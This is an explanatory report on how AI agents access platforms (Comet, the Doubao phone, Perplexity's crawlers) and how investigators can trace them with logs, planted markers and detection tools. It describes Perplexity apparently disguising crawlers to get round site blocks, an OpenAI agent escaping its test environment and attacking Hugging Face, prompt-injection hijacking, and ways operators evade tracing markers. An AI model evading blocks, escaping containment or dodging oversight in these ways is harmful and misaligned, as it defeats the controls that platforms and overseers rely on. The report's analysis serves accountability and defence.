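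Anthropic has blocked some copied clients, so it can sometimes infer that a client is not genuine. But it can be wrong, as the mistaken bans in January showed, and the subscriber suffers the consequences. One user in the Google thread said that OpenClaw had switched to the Antigravity login by default, and that they noticed only after it had been used for conversations. If so, Google restricted an account whose owner had not chosen to break the rule. The sanctions in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which range from warnings to termination, likewise apply to a user's access. Anthropic could press OpenCode directly only because its maintainers were known. When someone uses a borrowed token in a private script, Anthropic can contact only the subscriber.

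Sending OpenClaw's work through the genuine Claude Code fixes part of this, because Anthropic's own client is again controlling the pacing and sending error reports. But Claude Code only receives a task from OpenClaw. OpenClaw may have passed it on because its owner asked, because a timer went off, or because a stranger's message misled it, and probably only the records on the operator's computer would show which.

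## Agents that work the screen or scrape the page

An agent that can operate a platform's own website or app does not need to copy one. It looks at the page and works out where to click or type, and the site or app then sends the request. Earlier agents mostly fetched pages with simple command-line programs, which websites could recognise. Pattison and colleagues describe how websites lost much of their ability to tell agents from users once agents could work a browser competently.

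Some of these agents run on the user's device and others on a company's servers. Where an agent runs determines whose internet address the platform sees and who holds the login.

### Comet, an assistant inside the user's browser

Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, makes a web browser called Comet. When Amazon sued over Comet's use on its shopping site, several digital-rights and technology organisations filed a brief on Perplexity's side. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026) describes three components of Comet: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an Assistant that works inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser communicates with the website.

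Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy printer ink. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the open Amazon page and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's request. A model there picks the next step, such as typing the cartridge's name into the search box, and the servers send that instruction back. The Assistant types the name, the browser requests the search results from Amazon, and the Assistant takes another screenshot. This repeats until the task is finished.

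The login also stays on the user's computer. When the user signs in, Amazon's server gives the browser a *cookie*, a short piece of text that here serves as the session token. According to the brief, Perplexity's servers never receive the password. Comet uses a cookie that Amazon issued to Comet, whereas an outside harness on a Claude subscription used a token that Anthropic meant for another program.

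Amazon therefore has little to distinguish the Assistant's visits from the user's. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, reports in *State of the AI Bots* that Comet's requests appear to come from the user's home internet address. They also carry a Chrome user-agent string, because Comet shares Chrome's open-source code. Both details are broadly accurate, but they don't show whether a person or the Assistant clicked.

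Perplexity's servers receive the user's instructions, the screenshots, and sometimes relevant browsing history. The brief calls what they receive about the page "limited information", though it accepts that private details can enter the system when a page displays them. This understates it, because a screenshot of an order history includes the orders. If the Assistant buys the wrong ink, Amazon's log will probably show an ordinary purchase by the customer. Only Perplexity's records, if it keeps them, could show that a model chose the item.

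### The same browser in a company's cloud

A company can also run the browser on its own servers, or rent one from a provider such as Browserbase or Hyperbrowser, so the agent can keep working after the user shuts the laptop. But if the agent has to log in somewhere, the company's or the provider's machine stores the cookie. A break-in there could expose many customers' accounts at once, whereas a stolen laptop exposes only one person's.

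Unlike Comet's requests, these reach the website from a data centre, which suggests that an agent sent them, but this clue is unreliable. TollBit reports that rented browsers typically present themselves as standard Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, and that publishers cannot distinguish them from human visitors. A company that wants websites to recognise its agent can publish the IP addresses of its own servers, but it could hardly publish those of its customers' homes.

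Where the browser runs also matters legally. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an order against Comet, partly because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The law firm WSGR now advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their systems and other people's websites. Companies therefore have a legal reason to choose the design that is harder for websites to recognise.

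### An agent with system permissions: the Doubao phone

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, put its Doubao agent into a phone's operating system. The assistant appeared on December 1, 2025, on the Nubia M153, which the Chinese manufacturer ZTE sold to developers and people in the industry for 3,499 yuan (about $495). If a user asked for a milk tea, Doubao would try to open a delivery app, find the drink and choose a shop. It left the payment to the user.

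An ordinary app can't do this, because the operating system keeps apps apart. ByteDance first approached the large Chinese phone makers, according to *豆包正在制造它的“魂器”，中兴是第一个* (2026), an essay on the business site Huxiu. Those with their own AI models refused to open the core of their systems. Nubia agreed. It sold so few phones in China that the market researcher IDC did not list it separately. Nubia prepared about 30,000 units, which sold out.

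Nubia gave Doubao an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software create touches and key presses that apps treat as the user's own. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that Android typically reserves this permission for the phone manufacturer's system components. They also say it lets Doubao read the screen, but it covers only input. Doubao captures the screen with a separate permission, CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT, which a developer discusses in the post *聊一聊豆包AI手机助手高度敏感权限CAPTURE_SECURE_VIDEO_OUTPUT*. With both permissions, the assistant can operate an app it has no agreement with.

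Phone agents without such permissions can use *accessibility services*, the features that let people with disabilities operate a phone hands-free. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a Chinese study of six phones whose assistants used these features to see everything on the screen, including card passwords and chat logs, without notifying the user. On some phones, the features stayed on after the assistant had hailed a taxi. Doubao had deeper system access than these assistants, but it was not the first to read other companies' apps this way.

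### How the apps responded

*突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (符, 2026) reports that on December 2, some users found that WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, had logged them out after Doubao operated it, with a warning about an abnormal login environment. WeChat said it had taken no special action and that its existing security controls might have responded. ByteDance withdrew Doubao's WeChat function the next day.

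Other apps soon followed. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank displayed warnings asking users to turn the assistant off before continuing. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay blocked it too, and some Taobao users had to prove they were human. On December 5, ByteDance restricted Doubao in financial apps, competitive games, and apps that reward users for activity.

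The banks had a strong security argument. Sacks reports that they could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's. If a customer disputes a transfer, the bank needs to know whether the customer made it, and on this phone a genuine device and a valid login were no longer enough to show who had made it. On the day of the launch, a Chinese standards committee had published guidelines under which agents must not simulate a user to get past an app's verification.

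Doubao's team replied that the assistant needs the user's authorisation, leaves payments and identity checks to the user, and does not store screen content in the cloud for training. These safeguards address the worst financial risk but not the privacy complaint. In a video that spread widely before its removal, a user found their bank balance visible on other devices logged in to Doubao. 虎嗅 reports that Tencent's head, Pony Ma, publicly questioned the safety of sending screens to the cloud. Users can't tell from a promise about storage and training what leaves the phone while the agent is working, and friends whose messages are on the screen still have no say.

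Defenders of the phone thought the apps were protecting their business. A shopper who asks Doubao for the best-value phone may never look at the products Taobao would have recommended. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake," referring to its rivals. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, similarly said in comments published by the university that agents reduce the time people spend in apps, and with it the apps' advertising revenue. He also objected that ZTE had granted the permissions without the app developers' consent.

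Tencent does not oppose all agents. In June 2026, WeChat began letting developers of the small programs that run inside it authorise an AI to call their services. The first testers included the delivery company Meituan and the taxi service Didi. A developer can limit such a call to a defined function, so it is safer than a simulated tap. The arrangement also keeps WeChat in control of which AI gets the customer.

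### The position in late 2026

ByteDance changed its approach for the second phone. TechNode's *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999* (2026) reports that the consumer version of Doubao came out on September 14, 2026, and that the Nubia NaviX Ultra went on sale two days later from 5,999 yuan. It came with the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets an app's developer permit or refuse Doubao's automated control. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) explains that developers can set different rules for different pages and actions, and can refuse at any later time. Doubao says it will respond within three working days.

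For the first 30 days, Doubao operated only apps whose developers had agreed, along with the phone's own apps and ByteDance's. On October 14 it reversed the default, announcing that it would gradually begin operating every app whose developer had not refused, after first sorting apps by risk. By the end of that day 155 apps were on the refusal list, according to *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), an article from the technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). (Reports from earlier in the day give 151 or 153.) Tencent accounted for 66 of the 155 and Alibaba for 23. Users can still open all these apps by hand.

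The list gives some evidence about whether security or competition motivated the refusals. Banks and the three big telephone operators refused, and since they barely compete with ByteDance, security is the more likely reason. The AI chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. They handle private conversations, so security could be a reason, but they also compete directly with Doubao. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) interprets their refusal as a sign of competition over who controls access to the user. The list doesn't include any developer's reasons, so both explanations are inferences.

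SAEP makes the route only somewhat more official. It lets Doubao operate the app of a small developer who has never heard of the protocol, and that developer's silence is weak evidence of approval. Refusals also work only because ByteDance honours them. ByteDance is a known company that has made a public promise, so app developers can hold it to that, but they can't do the same with an agent whose operator has rewritten the code.

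A refusal may not end the conflict for the phone's owner either. On September 24, NaviX Ultra users who signed in to Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* received warnings about their device and lost their connection. Doubao said it had performed no operations in Tencent's games, and the cause remains unconfirmed. If Doubao is right, Tencent's system may have reacted to what the phone could do rather than to anything an agent did. *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission* (Hsiao, 2026) described the general position in September on whether apps would let an agent drive the phone as "mostly not yet", and the October list did little to change that.

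### How agents obtain pages and search results

An agent that only needs to read a page can do so without using the screen. Its harness requests the page directly, strips out the layout code and passes the text to the model. Many websites assemble their pages with scripts, so a harness may need a *headless browser*, which runs the scripts but displays no window.

The agent also has to find the page. Some vendors build a search index with their own *crawler*, a program that follows links and copies what it finds. Others can buy results from a company that scrapes them from a search engine, a practice that has led to lawsuits. Services such as Firecrawl and Apify collect individual pages for agents. The website's operator then deals with the intermediary and may never learn which agent requested the page, let alone which user.

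*AI Pulse How AI Bots Surface Your Content*, from Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, reports that some AI vendors don't do all their own scraping and estimates that evasive scrapers generate nearly three times as much traffic as the AI bots Akamai can identify. Businesses also scrape for other purposes, such as monitoring competitors' prices, so AI agents don't necessarily receive everything the evasive scrapers collect. Still, a count of named AI bots leaves out a large part of automated collection.

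### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare handles traffic for millions of websites and sells them protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in the issue. Its customers had complained that Perplexity could still reach their content after they blocked both of its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

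*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes how Cloudflare tested for this behavior. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, gave each a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots, and added firewall rules against Perplexity's two declared bots. When Cloudflare then asked Perplexity's search engine about the domains, it gave detailed answers about their content.

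Cloudflare found that when a website blocked Perplexity's declared bot, further requests arrived with the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. These requests came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and the addresses changed in response to blocks. Across its network, Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million of these requests a day to Perplexity, on top of 20 to 25 million under its declared name. When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared requests too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

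In the same test, by contrast, ChatGPT's bot read the robots.txt file and stopped. When the researchers replaced the robots.txt ban with a block page, the bot stopped again, and they saw no follow-up from any other bot.

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) argues that the company was not crawling, because its assistant fetches a page only when a user's question requires it, and neither stores the page nor trains on it. It points out that Google also lets user-triggered fetches override robots.txt. Perplexity also disputes the figure of 3 to 6 million requests, saying Cloudflare confused it with other customers of Browserbase, a provider of rented browsers. Perplexity put its own use of Browserbase at under 45,000 requests a day.

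On that figure, Perplexity would account for at most 1.5 per cent of the traffic Cloudflare attributed to it. Cloudflare says it identified the crawler with machine learning and network signals, but it did not publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat the attribution.

The test domains are better evidence than the traffic totals because hardly anyone besides Cloudflare knew they existed. Perplexity did not explain how content from those domains got into its answers. A few requests through a rented browser would have been enough to fetch it, and Perplexity admits using one for "highly specialized tasks". So Cloudflare may have greatly overestimated the traffic but still been right that Perplexity got around the blocks.

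Perplexity's point about users is partly right. Someone did ask about each test domain, so those requests were not bulk crawling, and it is debatable whether a file written for crawlers should bind a program that fetches one page for one person. But the website's owner had clearly refused this kind of visit by blocking Perplexity-User with a firewall rule, and a user's question doesn't explain why the next request should carry another browser's name.

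### One user's question and a training crawl

Whatever its merits as a defence, Perplexity's distinction matches the categories that network companies use. Akamai's *AI Pulse Circadian Rhythms Reveal AI Bot Behavior* sorts the declared bots by purpose, with a separate category for agents that complete whole tasks:

| Kind of bot | Why it visits a page | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | To gather text for training a model | GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic) |
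| Search crawler | To keep a search index up to date | OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI), PerplexityBot |
| Fetcher | To answer one user's request | ChatGPT-User (OpenAI), Perplexity-User |

A training crawler may copy a whole website that no user has asked about, and the AI company operating it alone decides to make the copy. A fetcher usually takes one or a few pages for a user who might otherwise have visited the site. The site may lose an advertising view either way, but a user's question prompts the fetch, and the vendor could in principle identify that user from its records.

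Bulk collection was much larger than user-requested fetching in 2025. Cloudflare (2025) estimates that crawling for training reached as much as 32 times the volume of user-requested fetching. The gap had probably narrowed a great deal by the end of the year, because user-requested fetching grew more than fifteenfold between January and early December, while OpenAI's GPTBot, which dominates the training figure, finished November only slightly above its January level. Cloudflare also found that another OpenAI bot, ChatGPT-User, made nearly three quarters of all user-requested fetches in July 2025.

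These figures depend on AI companies truthfully declaring what their bots are for. A website can't see what happens to a page after it reaches an AI company's server, so it can't verify the company's claim that the page was used for one answer and not added to a training set. Comet's visits to Amazon are probably missing from the user-requested total, because they would look to Cloudflare like a person shopping.

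## What the logs show and whether an agent can be traced

After an agent does harm, the platform, the operator and the model vendor may each hold part of the record. They keep records for different purposes, such as stopping spam or sending bills, and normally nothing links an entry in one set to the matching entry in another. How serious the problem is depends on the route the agent used.

### One false payment request, sent by two routes

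Suppose the dental clinic's agent misreads a note about late cancellations. At 9:14 p.m. it sends a patient a WhatsApp message asking for a $200 deposit that the clinic never meant to charge. The patient complains the next morning.

If the clinic uses the Business Platform, Meta can trace the access token to an administrator. Meta's record doesn't show whether an employee or a model wrote the text, but the administrator can open the agent's transcript for 9:14 and find the model call that produced the message.

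Suppose the receptionist had linked an agent to a personal account instead. WhatsApp can tell that the account sent the patient a message at 9:14, but it can't read the message without the patient's copy. If the receptionist denies writing it, WhatsApp may be able to establish that it came from a linked device rather than the phone, but that device could be a laptop, an agent or a thief's computer.

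The vendor's log shows the same information in both cases: the prompt, the model's output, the time and the account that made the call. The harness may report in its next call that the message was sent, but the vendor can't confirm this and has no reason to look, because the patient complained to somebody else.

| | Business Platform | Receptionist's linked device |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform has | Text, recipient, time, and the clinic's app and administrators | The receptionist's account, recipient and time, without the text |
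| What the operator's computer has | The instruction, the model's output and the command to send | The same, on whichever computer runs the agent |
| What the model vendor has | Prompt, output, time and account | The same |
| Missing link | Which model call produced the message; the clinic can look it up | Which program sent the message and who ran it; only the operator's computer connects these |

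On both routes, the platform records the account's owner as the sender, because a valid login or token identifies only the account. On the Business Platform, the owner is usually the party responsible for the agent, but the owner of a personal account may not be the person who deployed it.

### What the operator's computer keeps

Normally, only the operator's computer holds the instruction, the model's answer and the resulting action together. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces OpenClaw leaves there. They ran it on a virtual Linux machine, saved a copy of the disk after each action, and compared successive copies to find which files had changed.

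The most detailed record is the transcript of each conversation, which contains the user's messages, the model's replies, and each tool call with its inputs and result. Other files identify the model and its vendor, hold the WhatsApp credentials, and list the scheduled jobs that ran without a new request. An investigator with the receptionist's computer could find the 9:14 message, trace it to the note that prompted it, and learn which vendor to ask for more information.

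The transcript can also mislead. OpenClaw sometimes starts a helper agent for part of a task, and the helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as messages from the user. A reader of that file alone might conclude that a person gave the order. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which one agent passes a task to a second, which calls an outside service through a third-party add-on. The log contains the second agent's call but not the first agent's request. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain.

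Even a complete transcript may not explain why the agent acted. OpenClaw can store only the reasoning that the vendor returns, which for many leading models is a summary, and it doesn't keep the exact context the model received. The same request can also leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited the checklist that it reads at intervals. They suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent, or indeterminate. The deposit request would probably count as an ambiguous instruction, so people could still dispute whose mistake it was.

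The operator also controls these records and may have reason to delete them. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours. In the version that Gruber and Hilgert examined, a deleted conversation stayed on the disk under a new name, and a tool call that appeared in the runtime log but not in the transcript suggested tampering. An investigator can compare the two only while the log survives, so one who arrives two days later may be too late. OpenClaw has since moved its transcripts into a database, and it has a cleanup command for stored conversations. Routine maintenance could therefore destroy evidence unintentionally.

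### Evidence split between platform and vendor

Tracing an agent without the operator's computer requires matching the platform's evidence to the vendor's. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the obstacle an observability gap. The people affected can see what the agent does but not its model calls, while the vendor can see the calls and the account but not what the agent does with the model's answers.

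In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct it. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor from the attack data, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. The case was favourable for tracing because OpenAI was both vendor and operator and was already looking for the cause. If a customer's agent sent a single false payment request, the vendor would probably not notice.

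Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and legal orders, and that human attackers leave the same gap. They are concerned about volume, because agents work quickly and in large numbers. Each investigation needs several organisations to cooperate, which would be hard to justify for a $200 deposit.

### How many agents identify themselves

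Matching would be easier if agents identified themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. For seven, the developer publishes a stable user-agent string and a range of internet addresses, so a website can check that a visit comes from that product. Six use user-agent strings like Chrome's and connect from local or residential addresses.

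For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that the agent is an AI. The other two figures cover what a web server can detect, so the three do not add up to 30. Enterprise platforms, which make up 13 of the agents, generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys them. The clinic, if it used one, would decide whether to tell its patients that they are writing to a machine.

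Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and correspondence, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The study did not test the agents' behaviour, so some agents may disclose more than their developers have documented. The index also excludes anything that needs programming skill to set up, so the figures don't cover home-made scripts, whose authors have even less reason to publish an address range.

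This kind of identification shows which product made a request but rarely who was using it. ChatGPT Agent is the only agent in the index that signs its requests cryptographically. A website operator who recognises it can complain to OpenAI but still doesn't know which customer sent the agent.

### Tracing an agent with a planted marker

Chocron and colleagues propose using a canary, a piece of distinctive text, to find the customer's account. If an agent reads the canary and passes it to its model, the text appears in the vendor's log beside the account that made the call.

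The protocol has five parties. The *victim* reports the harm to an *authority*, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, which has an authenticated relationship with vendors. The *agent* calls a model through its *operator*'s account, and the *vendor* keeps a log of those calls for a limited time. The protocol doesn't require the agent or the operator to cooperate.

For the message from the receptionist's account, a trace would go as follows:

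1. The authority chooses a marker, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, and arranges for it to appear in the patient's reply.
2. It notes when the agent received the reply, then sends the marker and a narrow time window to every participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the model inputs of all sessions that were active in that window.
4. A vendor that finds a match gets a ranked list of sessions with their accounts. It can warn or suspend the account holder itself, or give the result to the authority for investigation or legal process.

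If the agent doesn't accept incoming messages, the authority has to predict where it will go next. The authority might put the marker on a page the agent checks repeatedly, or in a file on a server the agent is likely to attack, and record when the agent opens it. If the prediction is wrong, the trace fails, but nobody is falsely accused.

OpenClaw's owner-only allowlist for personal numbers could block the simpler version, because the patient's reply would never reach the model. The protocol also works best on an agent that is still active. If the agent has stopped, the authority could try searching for something the patient wrote earlier. Any passage of the agent's input can serve as a marker if it is long enough and unique within the window, so this works only if the patient wrote something distinctive and the agent read it.

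### Exact-text and meaning-based markers

A reference code is an exact-text marker, so the vendor can find it with an ordinary text search. A random code is also very unlikely to appear in anyone else's session. But the code is easily altered or lost. A voice agent may transcribe it wrongly, a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising the page, and an operator who wants to avoid tracing can have another program reword everything before the model receives it.

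A meaning-based marker is a property of the content that survives rewording, such as a caller's anger, a habit of speech, or the purpose and layout of a web page. The vendor detects it with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the property. Many unrelated conversations also include an angry caller, so a single property can't identify anyone. The authority therefore secretly draws a few properties from a long list, works all of them into the content, and asks the vendor for sessions that contain at least a set number of them.

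This secrecy is the main protection against an operator who knows the method. If the authority draws *k* properties and the vendor requires *m* matches, the operator has to remove at least *k* − *m* + 1 of the drawn properties to escape. With a list of 30 properties, five drawn and three matches required, an operator who reliably removes a fixed half of the list will escape in half of all draws, and has to remove 28 to be certain of escaping. Chocron and colleagues choose properties that matter to the agent's task, so heavy removal should also make the agent worse at its work; for example, a scam agent that can't tell an angry victim from a trusting one will persuade fewer people.

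### How well the markers worked

The team tested the protocol in three settings. For conversations, they had a small language model generate 200,000 twelve-turn exchanges. For web agents, they inserted markers into 10,000 real web pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. For hacking agents, they built an agent and gave it fifteen security exercises in which it had to recover hidden text from a website.

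Exact-text markers worked almost perfectly when nothing interfered. The search found every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the exercises, as long as the marker reached the model. When a filter stripped out strings that looked like tracking codes, markers in filenames still got through 90 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those in a page's hidden metadata. The same filter reduced the agent's success in the exercises from 46 to 27 per cent, and a filter written specifically to target markers reduced it to 9 per cent.

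The results for meaning-based markers were more mixed. In the runs below, the authority planted five properties, and the vendor required three matches for conversations and four in the other settings. Rephrasing means the operator rewords everything without knowing the list, while targeted rewriting replaces every listed property the operator's software finds.

| Setting | Marked sessions found, no evasion | After rephrasing | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
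|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Conversations, the setting closest to WhatsApp, were the easiest to disguise. Web pages repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text, so some evidence survives a rewrite, but a short message may express a property only once. Planting more properties made rewriting less effective. With nine planted, targeted rewriting lowered recovery only from 100 to 84.7 per cent. It also damaged the messages, doubling their length and removing more than a quarter of their names and numbers.

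The most informed operator tested had the vendor's detectors and dropped every session with suspiciously many of the listed properties. This prevents a match, but ordinary sessions contain such properties too. At a strict setting, the operator would have had to discard 84 per cent of unmarked conversations, which would ruin most businesses, legitimate or fraudulent. The loss for web pages was 45.9 per cent.

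Even a low error rate produces many wrong matches, because a vendor searches so many sessions at once. If 100,000 similar conversations were active during the window, an error rate of 1.5 per cent would return about 1,500 wrong ones along with the right one. The strict setting, which required six matches out of nine, had an error rate of 0.2 per cent, so it would still return about 200 wrong ones. It also missed the marked conversation about a fifth of the time. Such a list could help a vendor decide where to look, but it would be poor grounds for suspending anyone.

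The tests may also have overstated the method's performance. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more material to analyze. The team also used its own data rather than a vendor's live logs, and it tested the speed of exact-text search on no more than 13,000 sessions. The case for using exact-text markers against careless operators is strong, but meaning-based markers have shown promise only in the laboratory.

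### Where tracing fails

No vendor has a log if the operator runs the model on their own hardware, and Chocron and colleagues exclude agents run this way from the protocol. They argue that even sophisticated attackers depend on hosted models, and cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. The argument is convincing for difficult intrusions, where the best models give attackers an advantage. It is weaker for a false payment request, which a small model on a laptop could write.

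The authority also has to ask many vendors, because a message doesn't show which model wrote it. Some may refuse, keep too little data or be beyond the authority's legal reach. If no search finds a match, the authority can't tell whether the operator used one of those vendors or a private model.

A successful trace leads to an account, but the account may not belong to the person who caused the harm. A thief may have used a stolen session token, or an outsider may have hijacked the agent with prompt injection. In the second case, the operator's account made the calls, and what the operator owes the victim is a legal question that can't be settled from the log.

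### Privacy and the misuse of tracing requests

Searching a vendor's records by their text has a precedent. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known US federal search warrant to ask OpenAI for user data. The administrator of several child-abuse sites, while chatting with an undercover investigator, described using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and responses. The warrant asked OpenAI to identify the account behind them, and OpenAI apparently complied. The prompts and responses worked much as exact-text markers would, except that the suspect supplied them.

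Pfefferkorn considers that warrant properly limited because the long, specific passages are unlikely to match anyone else's. The worry is that later warrants will ask for everybody who typed a certain question. Google's experience suggests how fast such requests can grow. Investigators began asking it for every phone that had been in a given area at a given time, and these *geofence warrants* came to make up over a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. A model vendor could similarly change how it stores its logs, which would protect users and also end marker-based tracing.

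US law gives some protection against government demands. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and responses are the contents of communications under the Stored Communications Act, so investigators need a warrant to obtain them. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent for user content, while xAI's also mentions subpoenas and court orders. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location data from Google. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, the majority left lower courts to decide whether the geofence warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause.

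A marker search resembles a geofence warrant because the vendor examines everyone active in a time window. The resemblance is slight for a random code, since the vendor runs the search internally and should find only the session that received the code. It is much closer for meaning-based markers if the vendor gives the authority a list that includes 200 innocent customers. The protocol allows the vendor to act on a match without giving the authority any names, which would be better in minor cases.

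Private parties as well as the police could ask vendors to trace an agent, which raises a different danger. If a journalist used an agent to research a company, the company could put a marker on one of its pages, describe the visit as abuse, and ask vendors to identify the agent's operator. Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit their number, record them for audit, and review each match before acting. They would also keep each request secret from the operator. Secrecy keeps a fraudster from evading the search, but a journalist who didn't know about a request couldn't object to it and would have to rely on the vendor to refuse.

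### Unapproved agents on company computers

If the receptionist's agent runs on the front-desk computer, the clinic may be able to find it without help from WhatsApp or a model vendor. In *Detecting Shadow AI* (November 2026), Canale and Soulis grouped the traces that unapproved agents leave on Windows machines into six layers: the program's identity, its running processes, its network connections, installation records, configuration files and usage history.

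Claude Code left evidence in all six. A short home-made Python script that behaved like an agent left evidence in only two: a connection to Anthropic's servers and a command shell it opened. Windows otherwise recorded only that Python was running, which is normal on a programmer's computer. A company that checks its list of installed software would find Claude Code but miss the script.

Behaviour alone does not reliably distinguish AI agents from other software. Canale and Soulis ran the same scripts against ordinary online services instead of AI models, producing what they call behavioural twins. Two simple rules, which looked for a program with an encrypted connection and a command shell, flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Their own tool, Agent Detector, also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider. It flagged none of nine harmless workloads and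 found all twelve test agents in most of its five runs. A company should expect worse results, because the researchers had corrected the tool after earlier runs of the same test, used a single computer, and scanned within seconds of each agent's start.

Agent Detector's main weakness is timing. Many AI providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the tool has to check the names that Windows recently looked up, and those records expire after one to five minutes. An agent that opened its connection an hour ago may no longer be identifiable. In a separate test, 15 of 40 scans at random moments found an agent that connected only intermittently. The tool also missed a script that ran for five seconds, an agent inside the Linux system that Windows can host, and an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

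Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or messages. On the front-desk computer, it might establish that a program under the receptionist's login was in contact with Anthropic, but not that the program asked a patient for $200. The clinic would still know whom to question and which vendor's records to seek. The tool can also find some agents that marker-based tracing can't. In every run, it detected a simulated local model and the agent using it. But it works only on computers the company manages, so it wouldn't detect an agent that the receptionist runs at home.

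## Rate limits and abuse detection when agents pass as people

Tracing starts after someone has been harmed, but platforms also try to prevent harm. Two of their main tools, rate limits and abuse detection, don't require them to know who runs an agent. A rate limit caps how much an account, device or address can do in a given time. Abuse detection looks for activity that resembles spam, fraud or hostile automation. Platforms tuned both to human behavior, so an agent using a person's account may do damage while staying under the limit, or trigger an alarm while doing nothing wrong.

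### How a token bucket limits requests

Many services use a *token bucket* to limit requests. (These tokens are counters, not session tokens.) The bucket holds at most *B* tokens. The server adds *r* tokens a second until the bucket is full, and takes one out for each request. When the bucket is empty, the server refuses further requests or makes them wait. *B* therefore sets the largest burst, and *r* sets the request rate a client can sustain afterwards.

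In a period of *t* seconds, at most *B* + *rt* requests can pass, because the bucket starts with no more than *B* tokens and gains no more than *rt*. A client reaches this maximum if it starts with a full bucket and uses every token.

Suppose *B* is 20 and *r* is 0.5 per second. A person who opens a complicated page can send 20 requests at once and then one every two seconds. Over an hour, the limit allows 20 + 0.5 × 3,600 = 1,820 requests, and over a day, 43,220.

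Hardly anyone would make that many requests by hand. The limit has to allow for a person's busiest minute, and the platform relies on people not keeping up that pace for an hour. An agent can keep it up all night. Lowering *r* helps, but it also restricts people. To allow only 100 requests an hour with the same burst, the server would have to add one token every 45 seconds, and someone clicking quickly through a few pages would soon hit the limit.

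### One operator with several allowances

A platform also has to decide what each token bucket applies to. If each account has its own bucket, an operator with ten accounts can send 18,200 requests an hour while appearing to the platform as ten busy customers.

Limiting requests per device instead also has problems. The service identifies a device mostly from what the client reports, and a copied client can make up those details. A single cloud server may also run agents for hundreds of unrelated customers, who would then share one limit.

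Rate limits based on internet addresses also work poorly. A university or mobile network may put thousands of people behind one address, so a strict limit can lock out people who have never used an agent. Some agents also use many addresses in normal operation. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) recorded visits from two commercial cloud agents, Browser Use through 35 networks and Skyvern through 34. Nearly all the addresses looked like ordinary home or office connections.

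The obvious remedy is to give each operator a single rate limit across all its accounts. Meta can do this on the WhatsApp Business Platform because each company has registered its numbers together. For personal accounts, WhatsApp has to infer which ones have the same operator.

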